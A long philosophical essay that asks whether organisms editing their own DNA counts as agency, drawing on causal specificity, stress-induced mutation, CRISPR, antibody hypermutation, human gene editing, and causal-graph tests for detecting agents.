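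Most biologists accept that mutations occur by chance with respect to adaptation, a view that Merlin (2010) defends in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*. This means that a mutation isn't more likely to happen because it would be useful. Mutations can still have causes and be more common in some parts of the genome than in others.

### Measuring how much a need controls

Causal models can make this idea more precise through causal specificity, which is how finely one can set an effect by choosing among the values of its cause. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects specificity with David Lewis's notion of influence, in which varying the cause in many ways varies the effect in many ways. In his example, a radio's dial is a more specific cause than its on/off switch, because the dial determines which station one hears and the switch determines only whether one hears anything.

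Philosophers of biology took up specificity to argue about whether DNA is a special kind of cause. Ferreira Ruiz's *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (2021) describes Kenneth Waters's argument that it is. He argues that changing the sequence of DNA changes the resulting RNA in many precise ways, while changing the enzyme that makes the RNA mostly slows or stops production. To explain why editing one's own genome seems not to be agency, we need to treat DNA as the effect instead, and ask how finely an organism's needs control the DNA's sequence.

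Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed measuring specificity as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect:

*S* = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E* | do(*C*))

*H*(*E*) is the entropy of the effect, which is our uncertainty about it in bits. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains once we know which value someone has given the cause. Suppose someone sets a dial at random to one of eight settings, each of which produces a distinct outcome. Before we know the setting, the eight outcomes are equally likely, so our uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. Once we know it, no uncertainty remains, so the specificity is 3 bits. A reliable two-way switch has a specificity of 1 bit.

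Suppose a bacterium may face any of eight viruses, and a different mutation would protect it from each. All eight mutations are equally likely whichever virus it faces. Choosing the virus therefore leaves our uncertainty about the mutation at 3 bits, so the specificity is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. By contrast, a pancreas that responded to eight equally likely glucose levels with eight distinct amounts of insulin would have a specificity of 3 bits.

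Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that these figures depend on how often each value of the cause occurs. If someone leaves the eight-way dial on one setting 93% of the time and uses each of the others 1% of the time, its specificity falls to about 0.56 bits, although the dial hasn't changed. *Consilience in Causation* identifies the measure with an older one, effective information, which avoids this variation by making every value of the cause equally likely.

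The gap between 3 bits and 0 bits is an incomplete explanation because it covers only part of what happens to DNA. When a cell repairs one damaged letter, it usually uses the opposite strand as a template, which determines which of the four possible letters goes in. If all four are equally common, that is 2 bits, more than a thermostat needs to switch the heating on or off. Resisting a cigarette is the clearest case of agency among the three, yet the tempted person's response carries at most 1 bit, because she either smokes it or doesn't.

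Specificity also doesn't measure whether a response helps. A pancreas that released the least insulin when glucose was highest would still score 3 bits, even though it would kill the person. So we should say that something steers a change towards a need only if different needs produce different changes and those changes suit the needs.

A further difficulty, Ferreira Ruiz argues, is that specificity combines two independent properties, the range of values available and how tightly the cause and effect are connected. Two causes can therefore get the same score while differing in both. Suppose that settings 1 to 4 of a faulty dial produce stations 1 to 4 at random, and settings 5 to 8 produce stations 5 to 8 at random. The dial scores 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the same as a perfect two-way switch. Blind mutation has a huge range and no connection to need, while someone resisting a cigarette has almost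 no range but may have a very tight connection. If either property matters for agency, it is surely the tightness of the connection.

### When the rate responds but the direction doesn't

Mutation sometimes depends on an organism's circumstances. *What is mutation?* (Fitzgerald and Rosenberg, 2019) reviews evidence that starving *E. coli* mutate more because they repair their DNA differently. A well-fed cell usually repairs a broken chromosome accurately by copying from an intact one. During starvation, the cell's general stress response lets error-prone enzymes take part in the repair, or leaves their errors in place, so new mutations accumulate near the break.

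When experimenters switch on the stress response in cells that aren't starving, the cells' DNA repair still becomes error-prone, so the mutations aren't just a result of starvation damaging DNA. In a causal model, the experimenters have set the stress response directly and found that it changes the mutation rate. A search of the whole genome found 93 genes that contribute to the process, more than half of which help to sense or signal stress.

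*Stress-Induced Mutagenesis, Gambler Cells, and Stealth Targeting Antibiotic-Induced Evolution* reports that more than 80% of 787 natural isolates of *E. coli* mutate more under stress, and that this ability varies with where the bacteria live. This suggests that natural selection has favoured the ability, and that the mutations are not just an unfortunate by-product of emergency repairs. Most new mutations do nothing or do harm, but the ability could help a population in serious trouble because one of them might let it survive.

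This gives the bacterium little control over its mutations. Suppose that it mutates 10% of the time when it is comfortable and 50% of the time when it is stressed, and that both conditions are equally common. (Real rates are far lower.) The specificity of stress for whether the bacterium mutates is then about 0.15 bits. But if all the possible mutations remain equally likely when it does mutate, stress has no effect on which one it gets, and the specificity of stress for which mutation occurs is zero.

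There is some evidence that the kind of stress carries information about the kind of mutation. *The road not taken* (Agashe, 2017) discusses experiments in which Maharjan and Ferenci limited different nutrients. Only shortages of phosphorus and carbon raised the total mutation rate, but each shortage produced its own mixture of mutations. With the six nutritional states compared in *A shifting mutational landscape in 6 nutritional states*, this information could in principle reach 2.6 bits without making any useful mutation more likely. To show steering, experiments would have to find that a phosphorus shortage favours mutations that help with that shortage.

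The best candidate for that kind of bias is the location of the mutations. Fitzgerald and Rosenberg note that chromosomes may break more often in genes the cell is using heavily, and a starving cell is likely to be using genes that matter during starvation. Mutations might then tend to fall where a change could help. But they say more work is needed to find out whether bacteria have evolved such a bias. Even if they have, it would direct mutations to useful genes without favoring useful versions of those genes.

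### Immune systems that rewrite DNA

Bacteria can also change their DNA in a way that does depend on what attacks them. In the CRISPR system, a bacterium that survives a virus attack can insert a short piece of the virus's DNA into its own chromosome. RNA copies of this piece then guide an enzyme to cut up any matching DNA that enters later. If eight viruses each leave a different piece, the specificity of the virus for the stored sequence is 3 bits, and the change suits the need. The bacterium's descendants inherit the stored piece, which is why *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* associates CRISPR with Lamarck's idea of inheriting acquired traits and contrasts it with spontaneous mutation.

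A bacterium sometimes stores a piece of its own DNA by mistake and then attacks its own chromosome. So the cell stores whatever DNA it happens to capture, and this serves its needs only because that DNA is usually viral. But the pancreas also relies on a stand-in for the body's needs. It responds to glucose, even when an experimenter injects it. If we credit the organism with regulating its blood sugar, it is hard to see why we shouldn't credit the bacterium with vaccinating itself.

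Antibodies are a more complicated case. As an immune cell matures, it cuts and rejoins segments of its antibody genes largely at random, before it has met any germ. The body therefore has an enormous variety of antibodies, most of which it will never use. During an infection, the cells whose antibodies stick to the germ multiply, and an enzyme mutates their antibody genes at roughly a million times the usual rate, a process called hypermutation. Most of these mutations make no difference or make the antibody worse, but cells with better antibodies are more likely to receive signals to survive, so the antibodies get better at binding the germ over the next few weeks.

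The specificity of this process depends on when we measure it. Suppose there are eight possible germs and eight possible mutations, each of which improves binding to just one germ. Immediately after a cell mutates, the specificity of the germ for the mutation is 0 bits, as in Luria and Delbrück's bacteria. If only the cells with the right mutation survive, the specificity among the survivors is 3 bits. The mutations are still blind, and the body gains the specificity by eliminating cells with the wrong mutations.

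The same sorting happened on Luria and Delbrück's plates, where only resistant bacteria survived. But each bacterium that died was a whole organism, so no organism adjusted to the virus. The immune cells that die are only parts of a person, who comes out of the infection with better antibodies. In the person as a whole, hypermutation responds to its own results, much as insulin release does. So the claim that nothing in the organism steers changes to its DNA is false of the person, though it is true of each cell at the moment it mutates.

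### Do cells engineer their own genomes?

The biochemist James Shapiro thinks cases like these should change how we think about all genomes. In *Living Organisms Author Their Read-Write Genomes in Evolution* (2017), he argues that the genome is more like a computer file that cells can edit than a read-only memory that changes by accident. He calls the ways cells cut, copy and move their DNA "natural genetic engineering". He says natural selection only tests changes that have already happened, so it can't explain where new traits come from. *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream* takes a similar view, and points out that scientists' gene editing often relies on tools that bacteria already had.

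If organisms write their own genomes, then editing one's own genome might be one of the oldest forms of agency. But much of Shapiro's evidence shows only that genomes change because of things cells do, rather than solely because of copying errors or outside damage. That isn't enough to show that the organism itself writes its genome. A woman's immune cells can give her diabetes without her doing anything.

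Bread wheat, one of Shapiro's own examples, arose when emmer wheat crossed with a goat grass and the hybrid kept the chromosomes of both. Shapiro quotes the botanist Ledyard Stebbins's remark that we can't always predict whether a hybrid will be worthless or priceless. The plants produced the new genome by crossing, and it turned out to be very useful to people, but nothing in either plant made a useful combination more likely than a useless one.

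Other supporters go further than Shapiro's talk of authorship. *Cellular and Natural Viral Engineering in Cognition-Based Evolution* claims that cells measure, communicate and predict, and that they deploy their resources with purpose. In *Natural genetic engineering*, a friendly review of Shapiro's book on evolution, Ussery (2011) focuses more on what genomes look like. Genomes gain and lose whole chunks, which often contain sets of genes that work together. Moving such a set is more likely to produce something useful than changing letters at random, so it is a better way of searching, but it doesn't follow that the cell is looking for anything in particular.

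The theoretical biologist Paulien Hogeweg reviewed the same book less favourably. In *James A. Shapiro* (2012), she accepts the biology, including the sections on CRISPR and the immune system, but thinks Shapiro grossly oversells it. She thinks that calling cells "cognitive" or "thoughtful" explains little and doesn't help anyone decide what to study next. She also objects that he leaves out how evolution produced such versatile genomes. Her own simulations start with random mutations and selection, and over many generations they produce genomes organised so that later mutations are more likely to be helpful.

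Hogeweg's results make Shapiro's stronger language unnecessary, since a bias towards useful changes can arise without any cell knowing what it needs. They don't show that such changes aren't something the organism does. Natural selection produced the pancreas too, and if we let that count against agency in one case, we have to let it count in the other. (Some would say that the population is what adapts here, which changes what we are treating as the agent.)

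### Changes that nobody can correct

Even when a need steers a change to DNA, the change may seem too crude to be an action. Someone reaching for a cup can adjust her hand on the way, whereas someone who edits a gene apparently has to wait for the result. Two well-known human cases show how much this ability to adjust varies.

In 2017, the biohacker Josiah Zayner stood in front of an audience and injected his forearm with DNA for a CRISPR system. He had designed it to disable the gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. His muscles didn't visibly grow. After the injection, he couldn't guide the molecules to the right cells or stop them from cutting in the wrong place.

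In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a base editor made specifically for him. A base editor changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. The baby had a severe shortage of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. His doctors began with a low dose, watched how he responded, and gave him two more doses over the following weeks. He was then able to eat more protein and take less medicine.

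The doctors couldn't correct an individual edit either, but they could monitor the treatment as a whole and adjust it, as they would a course of insulin, though with weeks between doses. So changes to the genome can sometimes be monitored and corrected. Cells do this constantly as they copy their DNA. The copying enzyme removes most of the wrong letters just after adding them, and other enzymes catch many of those it misses.

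An intervention can also be an action even if the person can't correct it once it has begun. A dart player can't adjust a dart after it leaves her hand, but she still threw it, and if it lands where she aimed, she hit the target. Zayner's injection was an action in the same way, whatever the molecules went on to do. But the lack of correction does affect how much of the result we should credit to him. If his muscles had grown because the CRISPR system cut the wrong gene, he would have been lucky, like a dart player whose dart bounces off the wall into the bullseye.

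Correction isn't sufficient for an edit to be an action. The enzyme that copies DNA monitors and corrects it far more closely than Zayner could, but hardly anyone thinks that a person acts every time the enzyme removes a letter. Since correction isn't necessary either, the intuition can't depend on it.

### Altering what produces the agent

Another possible explanation is that the genome is too basic for an agent to act on. On this view, a person governs her movements and, to some extent, her cravings and blood sugar, but her genome helped build the person who does the governing. Editing it therefore seems more like changing the agent's design than exercising her control.

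In a causal model, editing one's own genome changes a mechanism instead of setting a variable. That doesn't explain why it seems not to be agency, because a patient who adopts a better dosing rule also changes a mechanism, and we readily call that an action. People change the mechanisms that produce their behaviour whenever they learn a language, train for a race or go into therapy. If anything, these seem like more impressive exercises of agency than raising a hand.

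Most edits don't affect what makes someone an agent. The baby's treatment changed an enzyme in his liver. It may have protected his brain from ammonia, but a strict diet would do that too, and following a diet doesn't bypass anyone's agency.

A harder case is an edit that changes what someone wants. The liver breaks down nicotine mainly with an enzyme called CYP2A6, and people with slow versions of it tend to smoke less. Suppose a smoker could edit the gene in her liver to slow the enzyme down, and did so because she wanted to quit. Her cravings might then come less often. The edit would be an act of self-control, since she would be arranging in advance to face less temptation. Unlike locking the packet in a drawer, it acts on the craving itself, but so does a nicotine patch, and wearing a patch doesn't seem to produce a new agent.

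This explanation has some force when a change goes deep enough. If an edit replaced everything a person cared about, we would have reason to doubt that the person who woke up afterwards was still carrying out the plan of the person who chose it. But brain surgery or a drug could raise the same doubt, and editing genes in the liver doesn't. The doubt therefore depends on how much of the agent a change alters, not on whether the change is made by editing her DNA.

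### Effects that come late, or in someone else

Changes to a genome seem to belong to a slower process than other interventions on oneself. Insulin works within the hour, and a smoker resists a cigarette as soon as they put it down. In Luria and Delbrück's experiment, the mutation that let some bacteria survive a virus may have happened many cell divisions before any exposure to it.

Slowness alone can't be what matters. Someone who stops smoking at 40 may not notice the main benefit until she is 70, and someone who writes a will acts to bring about effects she won't live to see. Some changes to DNA are also fast. Hypermutation improves antibodies within weeks, and the baby's doctors saw signs of improvement about as quickly. A long delay makes a process harder to guide, but then the guidance is what matters, and a person can guide a course of treatment for years.

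A self-intervention, by definition, changes the system that makes it, so a parent who edits an embryo is intervening on someone else. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A court later sent him to prison for it, and nobody doubted that he had acted. So if a change to DNA takes effect only in the next generation, that can show that it isn't a *self*-intervention, but not whether it is an exercise of agency.

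A bacterium reproduces by dividing in two, and neither half has a better claim to be the original, so the line between self and descendant is blurred. If it stores a piece of viral DNA and then divides, we can say that it protected itself or that it protected its offspring. Either way, the protection came from the first cell's response to a virus. The bacterium that mutated and founded a resistant family had no virus to respond to. Both bacteria passed on their changes, but they differ in whether the change responded to a need.

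### Is a deliberate edit simply an action?

Someone who chooses to edit her own genome can meet every condition that made injecting insulin an action. She has a reason for the edit, and she can refuse it or stop the treatment between doses. Unlike an ordinary mutation, the change also depends on her needs. If she had a different faulty gene, she would ask for a different edit. With eight treatable faults and an editor for each, the specificity of the fault for the edit would be 3 bits, and the edit would suit the fault.

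Molecules carry out the edit in a person's cells, just as they carry out the effects of injected insulin. When a woman injects insulin, the hormone causes her muscle cells to move glucose transporters to their surface, and she has no more control over this than Zayner had over his CRISPR system. We say that she lowered her blood sugar because she knew what the insulin would do and used it for that purpose. If gene editing becomes as reliable as insulin, there will be no reason to describe it differently.

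Having doctors make the edit doesn't change this much. A patient who asks them to edit her liver cells shares the work with them, as Sally shares her plan with the friend who locks the fridge. The doctors would undermine her agency only if they pursued some goal of their own. The baby treated in Philadelphia had the most successful edit of its kind, but he didn't choose it or know about it, so his parents and doctors were the ones who acted. Zayner's experiment is the better example of someone editing his own genome, even though it had no visible effect.

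The contrast between regulating blood sugar and changing the genome doesn't hold for deliberate edits, so it can only be about what the body's own machinery does. It fails there too. Insulin release responds to need and ordinary mutation doesn't, but DNA repair, bacterial CRISPR and the selection that follows hypermutation also respond to need. The intuition probably seems to be about genomes because random mutation is the change to DNA that most people learn about first.

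We can check this by swapping the two cases. Suppose an organism's pancreas released random amounts of insulin whatever the organism had eaten, while its liver cells detected a missing enzyme and rewrote the faulty gene. It would then be natural to say that the organism was repairing itself by editing its genome, and that its blood sugar was just something that happened to it.

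## Does the system change how it acts on itself when the consequences change?

A pancreas releases insulin when glucose is high, and this helps only because insulin lowers glucose. If insulin started to raise glucose instead, would the pancreas stop releasing it? A system can respond to a need without responding to whether its response works.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay that size if the pipe were wider. The definition therefore excludes systems that succeed only by accident. It elaborates the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons.

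### Mr Jones's sprinkler

*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. An ordinary causal graph of this has two variables, whether the sprinkler is on and how green the grass is, with an arrow from the first to the second. The graph would be the same if a timer ran the sprinkler.

To distinguish Mr Jones from a timer, we give each variable a mechanism node, with an arrow to that variable, which represents how the variable depends on its causes. The grass's mechanism node represents how the grass responds to water, and the sprinkler's represents the watering policy. Suppose someone intervenes on the grass's mechanism by replacing the lawn with a type of grass that needs little water. If Mr Jones waters less from then on, we draw an arrow from the grass's mechanism to the watering policy.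 A timer would water as much as before, so its graph has no such arrow. Both graphs are called mechanised causal graphs.

The new arrow runs in the opposite direction to the one from sprinkler to grass, and MacDermott and colleagues call this "backwards causality". Mr Jones finds out about the new grass before he decides how much to water it, so nothing travels back in time.

Many causal models assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, so they rule out arrows between mechanisms. This assumption is reasonable for the law relating altitude to air temperature, which doesn't vary with how high a country's towns are. Kenton and colleagues point out that it fails for agents' policies, and in a sense they look for agents where it fails.

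### Finding decisions and goals

An arrow into a policy shows that the policy responds to something, but it doesn't show what the agent cares about. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

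If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time. So the mouse's policy responds to both the cheese and the ice.

Now suppose the experimenters feed the mouse according to the toss of a coin, wherever it ends up, and let it learn this. A mouse that only wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer matters. It cared about its position only as a means. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

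- The policy still responds to the other mechanism after the experimenters have cut that mechanism's variable off from everything it affects.
- The policy stops responding once they have cut the decision itself off from everything it affects.

The second condition excludes behaviour that changes for some reason unrelated to its effects. The whole procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose the variables, including a mechanism for each. For every pair, hold everything else fixed, vary one, and draw an arrow if the other changes.
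2. Test which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
3. Label a variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if its mechanism sends one out.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct graph of which agent makes each decision, and to what end, under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents. Agents must choose the best available policy in every situation, whatever the experimenters change, and must always break ties in the same way. Only decisions may have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. The experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

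No person or animal meets the second assumption, but the fourth, that only an agent's decision adapts in this way, matters more here. So the theorem proves that if only agents adapt to consequences, one can find them by looking for adaptation, not that adapting makes something an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions.

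### Reversing insulin

In the toy glucose loop, the pancreas releases *i* = *d*/2 units of insulin when glucose is *d* above its target. Suppose each unit now adds one millimole per litre instead of removing one, so that *d*<sub>t+1</sub> = *d*<sub>t</sub> + *i*<sub>t</sub>. After a meal that raises glucose by 4, *d* goes from 4 to 6, then 9, then 13.5. The pancreas releases 2 units, then 3, then 4.5, because each release raises glucose further and so makes the next release larger.

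A woman who injects insulin by the same rule would begin in the same way. She injects 2 units and her glucose rises to 6 above the target, then injects 3 and it rises to 9. She would probably then suspect the insulin and stop. If she worked out what had happened, she might even reverse her policy and keep the insulin for when her glucose was too low. At 2 below the target, for example, one unit would bring her to 1 below.

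The criterion therefore separates the pancreas from the woman, which feedback control couldn't do, and groups the pancreas with the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say that if a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. (Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, and natural selection might have produced a different pancreas.) An insulin pump with a fixed program also fails, but one that kept re-estimating insulin's effect from its readings would pass and have some agency of its own.

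The definition is about a system's policy, which can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Suppose that each unit of insulin removes only half as much glucose as usual. The deviation then runs 4, 3, 2.25, 1.7, and the pancreas eventually releases 8 units in total instead of the usual 4. It seems to have adapted to the weaker insulin, but its rule is still *i* = *d*/2.

A real pancreas is less rigid than this. During pregnancy, insulin becomes less effective, and the beta-cells release more of it at a given level of glucose, which is a change of policy. But pregnancy hormones also act on the beta-cells directly, so the policy might change even if insulin stayed just as effective. To test whether the beta-cells respond to the loss of effectiveness itself, one would have to hold the hormones fixed and change only how well insulin works, as the first step of the procedure requires.

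The pancreas could also pass the test by luck. Long exposure to high glucose damages beta-cells, which then release less insulin. If the reversal lasted for months, the pancreas might therefore cut its insulin output, which is what the person would need. An experimenter would see the policy change with the consequences and in the right direction. But the same damage occurs when insulin merely works weakly, and releasing less of it is then harmful.

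A single successful adaptation is weak evidence of agency. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring adaptation in several ways, including how fast the system adapts, how well it does compared with the best it could have done, and how many different changes it adapts to. A worn-out pancreas does badly on the last measure. The woman would do well, because she would inject more if her insulin were weak and less if it were strong.

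### Resisting something harmless

Sally refuses the key lime pie because she thinks it will ruin her diet. Suppose her doctor convinces her that it won't. If she then orders the pie, her refusals depended on their consequences. If she still refuses, resisting may have become a habit. Similarly, Frog might keep picturing cookies as lumps of fat after learning that they were harmless.

But she may have another reason to refuse. If she promised her sister that she would give up dessert, the doctor's news won't change what she does, even though she is still controlling herself. To detect this, we would have to add a variable for whether she keeps her promise, and see whether she eats the pie once her sister releases her from it. So someone may fail the test only because the experimenters changed a consequence she didn't care about.

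This makes it hard to show that something isn't an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes an extreme case. If we suppose that a system values every outcome equally, whatever it does is the best it could do, so anything counts as an agent. The paper therefore defines a "non-trivial" agent, whose policy must also differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A pancreas that always followed *i* = *d*/2 would be at most a trivial agent.

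Changing what the pie does is also an imperfect parallel to reversing insulin, because the pie affects Sally if she eats it, whereas self-control is something she does to her own craving or behaviour. A closer parallel would be to change what resisting does, so that gritting her teeth made the craving stronger. If she was gritting her teeth to keep to her diet, she would then try something else, such as talking to a friend or leaving the table.

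The procedure can misidentify who made a decision if Sally asks her friend to lock the fridge. Kenton and colleagues show that when a person and a robot assistant share a single utility, the procedure wrongly attributes all the decisions to one agent. Similarly, if Sally and her friend both care only about Sally's diet, the procedure would treat the request and the locking as decisions by the same agent, even though Sally made the request and her friend locked the fridge.

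### Changes to DNA

Luria and Delbrück's bacteria fail the test because they mutated at the same rate whatever the mutations did. Starving bacteria are a better candidate because they mutate more under stress, which is something like a policy. Suppose experimenters killed every bacterium that mutated while starving. Later generations might mutate less, because the survivors would tend to be those least prone to mutate, but no individual bacterium would learn to stop.

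Other changes to DNA respond to need but still fail this test. A bacterium that attacks its own chromosome after storing the wrong DNA doesn't then store DNA more cautiously. Antibody selection comes closer to passing, since the body's antibodies change to suit the germ. But cells whose antibodies bind well still seem to be the ones that survive, even when binding does harm. In dengue, for instance, antibodies that bind to the virus without disabling it can help it enter cells. This is probably the nearest thing in nature to reversed insulin, and nothing suggests that the immune system then starts to favour antibodies that bind badly.

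Someone who chooses gene editing passes this test easily, because she would refuse a second dose if the first had the opposite effect to the one she wanted.

The test therefore groups the cases the same way Steward's idea of discretion did. Injecting insulin, resisting a craving and booking gene editing count as agency, while insulin release and DNA repair don't. Unlike on Steward's account, a fully determined chooser can pass the test if different consequences would have determined a different choice.

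### Changes that the agent has no chance to adapt to

Suppose the woman with diabetes injects glucagon from a single vial mislabelled as insulin, and her glucose rises. We can't infer anything about her agency from this, because she had no chance to adapt. If all her vials contained glucagon from then on, she could discover this and change what she did.

Kenton and colleagues call the first kind of change a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. A post-policy intervention occurs after the agent has settled on a policy, and in a mechanised graph it sets an ordinary variable. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and the agent can take it into account.

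They also show that an arrow between mechanisms can represent ordinary learning. Suppose a gambler chooses between two slot machines in each of two rounds, and her policy in the second round depends on which machine she chose in the first and what it paid. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the graph, a direct arrow runs from how the machines pay out in the first round to her policy in the second. We then merge the two rounds, treating how the machines pay out as one mechanism and her policy as another. The arrow from the payout mechanism to her policy summarises what she learns from playing.

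So a test has to last long enough for the system to learn. The woman might learn from two bad injections, work out the mistake from an odd smell in the vial, or get a call from the pharmacist. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's names for agents that adapt in these ways. "Skinnerian" agents learn from experience, "Popperian" agents plan, and "Gregorian" agents learn from others. Dennett's "Darwinian" agents adapt only by evolving, so almost any organism would pass a test that lasted long enough.

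Some self-interventions deliberately remove the chance to adapt. If Sally learns at six that the pie is harmless, but her friend still won't give her the key, the fridge stays shut. Her policy at noon can depend on what she knows about pies and cravings, but the lock stays in place whatever she learns later. By this test, her agency therefore lies in her request to have the fridge locked.

Kenton and colleagues also consider agents whose actions someone else modifies. In a model by Langlois and Everitt, an AI system chooses an action, but a human can override it. The system doesn't see the override when it chooses, but it may know how the human tends to override it, and it will generally do worse if it ignores this. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of overriding to the system's policy.

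We can treat a craving as an override too. Suppose that when Sally decides in the afternoon not to have dessert, her decision holds nine times out of ten if she has eaten lunch and three times out of ten if she hasn't. If she knows this and therefore eats lunch, or chooses a restaurant that doesn't serve pie, she is adapting to how her decisions turn into behaviour. Someone who makes the same resolution every afternoon and breaks it every evening isn't doing that, even if she responds sensibly to every new fact about pies. So a person can pass the test when it is applied to her diet but fail it when it is applied to her own weakness of will.

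### Choosing how one will adapt

People also care about their own agency, and may want to keep their ability to change their minds. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we could probably model such preferences by adding "mechanism nodes for mechanism nodes". They don't develop the idea, but it is directly relevant to self-modification.

In the insulin case, the variables are the dose and the glucose level, and their mechanisms are the dosing policy and the effect of insulin. A further layer would represent how the woman arrives at her policy. She might adjust it after each injection, or hand the dosing over to a pump whose program never changes.

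Whether she should dose herself or use the pump depends on how stable insulin's effect is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when she doses herself she has five bad days a year from ordinary mistakes, plus two more each time insulin's effect changes. With the pump she has one bad day a year, plus twenty each time the effect changes. If the effect never changes, the pump is better, with one bad day a year instead of five. If it changes once a year, dosing herself is better, with seven bad days instead of twenty-one. If she would choose differently depending on how often she expected the effect to change, she is adapting the way she adapts.

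The original graphs can represent a policy that responds to insulin's effect, but not someone deciding whether her policy should keep responding to it. Each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism, mechanisms have no mechanisms of their own, and no variable can have an arrow to itself.

The extra layer would help explain which self-modifications threaten agency. An edit that slowed the breakdown of nicotine would change how smoking affected a smoker's cravings, and she could adjust her behaviour in response. An edit that stopped her from learning from bad results would be far more serious, because it would remove the arrow that made her an agent on this definition. The worry about altering what produces the agent seems justified in that case. Handing over to the pump does the same thing on a small scale.

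One could ask for more layers, but there is no need once nothing the person does depends on the next one. Testing even the third layer would be hard, because experimenters would have to vary how often insulin's effect changed and then observe over several years how the woman chose to manage her doses.

### Can anyone carry out the test?

The procedure requires experimenters to set mechanisms as well as variables, and critics doubt that they can. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post about the paper, Roman Leventov argues that they haven't given a valid method for discovering agents from data. He thinks a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if we can't intervene on it and know it only through the variable it governs. He would treat such mechanisms as beliefs, so the arrows would run from the variables to the mechanisms, as when the mouse slips and forms a view of how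 slippery the ice is.

Leventov also objects that no clear boundary separates variables from mechanisms, since a reflective agent can change its policy after a single event. For example, we could say that the woman who stops after her second injection gave up her old policy, or that her policy never changed because it was always to inject insulin unless that seemed to make things worse.

Another commenter, Ryan Carey, asks how we know what counts as a policy, and whether a spinal reflex is one. He adds that an action can't literally affect the policy that produced it, so some representation of the action's influence must shape the policy instead. Someone then has to decide which states of an ant or a person count as such representations. Carey concludes that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

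Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied in the same discussion that the method does depend on dividing the variables, but that repeated rounds supply a natural division, as in the gambler's case. He told another reader that the experiments don't have to be practical, because experiments that could be run in principle still help clarify our thinking. These replies don't fully answer Leventov's complaint that some mechanisms allow no experiment even in principle. Kenton and colleagues come close to his view themselves when they require a clear way to set every mechanism. The abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), also limits the claim to a given set of variables and certain assumptions.

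The objection is more serious in some cases than in others. For the syringe, the experiment would be to fill the vials with glucagon, which is easy to describe, though nobody should do it. For the pancreas, a drip could add two millimoles of glucose for every one that the insulin removed, so that releasing insulin raised glucose overall. For DNA repair, one could split the gene for a toxin so that repairing the break switched the toxin on. The toxin would have to be mild and the breaks frequent, or the cell would die before it could respond. These mechanisms are all real, but the full procedure also requires holding everything else fixed, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold fixed everything else Sally wants.

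Telling someone about a change raises a subtler problem. If the doctor lies to Sally about the pie, she will order it just as she would if the claim were true, so her policy depends on what she believes about the pie, not directly on what the pie does. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) describes a general form of this problem. To know whether an action is an intervention on one variable, we have to know whether it affects the others only through that variable, which already assumes a causal model. The paper proposes starting from a set of elementary actions instead, and defining the causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism.

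The problem may have no perfect solution, because *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that no interpretation of causal models can both avoid circularity and satisfy a set of natural requirements. An interpretation that gives up some of the requirements may still let us show that a model is false. This difficulty applies to causal models in general, so it gives no special reason to reject this test of agency. For Sally, the dependence on belief seems harmless, because acting on what one believes about the consequences is a large part of what people mean by agency.

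### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

The procedure labels a variable as either a decision or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which MacDermott and Everitt also worked on, offers a measure that comes in degrees. For a given goal, it finds the most random policy that achieves each level of success the system could reach. The more accurately the best-fitting of these policies predicts what the system does, the more goal-directed the system is.

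Suppose a simplified pancreas releases either a lot of insulin or a little, and 90% of the time it releases the amount that keeps glucose steady. The policy that predicts it best also picks the right amount 90% of the time. Its predictions are better than a coin toss by 1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1, or about 0.53 bits. A pancreas that always released the right amount would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

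If insulin's effect reversed, the same pancreas would make the wrong choice 90% of the time. Its score would still be 0.53 bits, because the measure includes very low levels of success, and a policy that fails 90% of the time predicts this behaviour just as well. The score therefore reflects how closely a system's behaviour is tied to a goal, but a high score doesn't show that the system would change its behaviour if that behaviour began to work against the goal.

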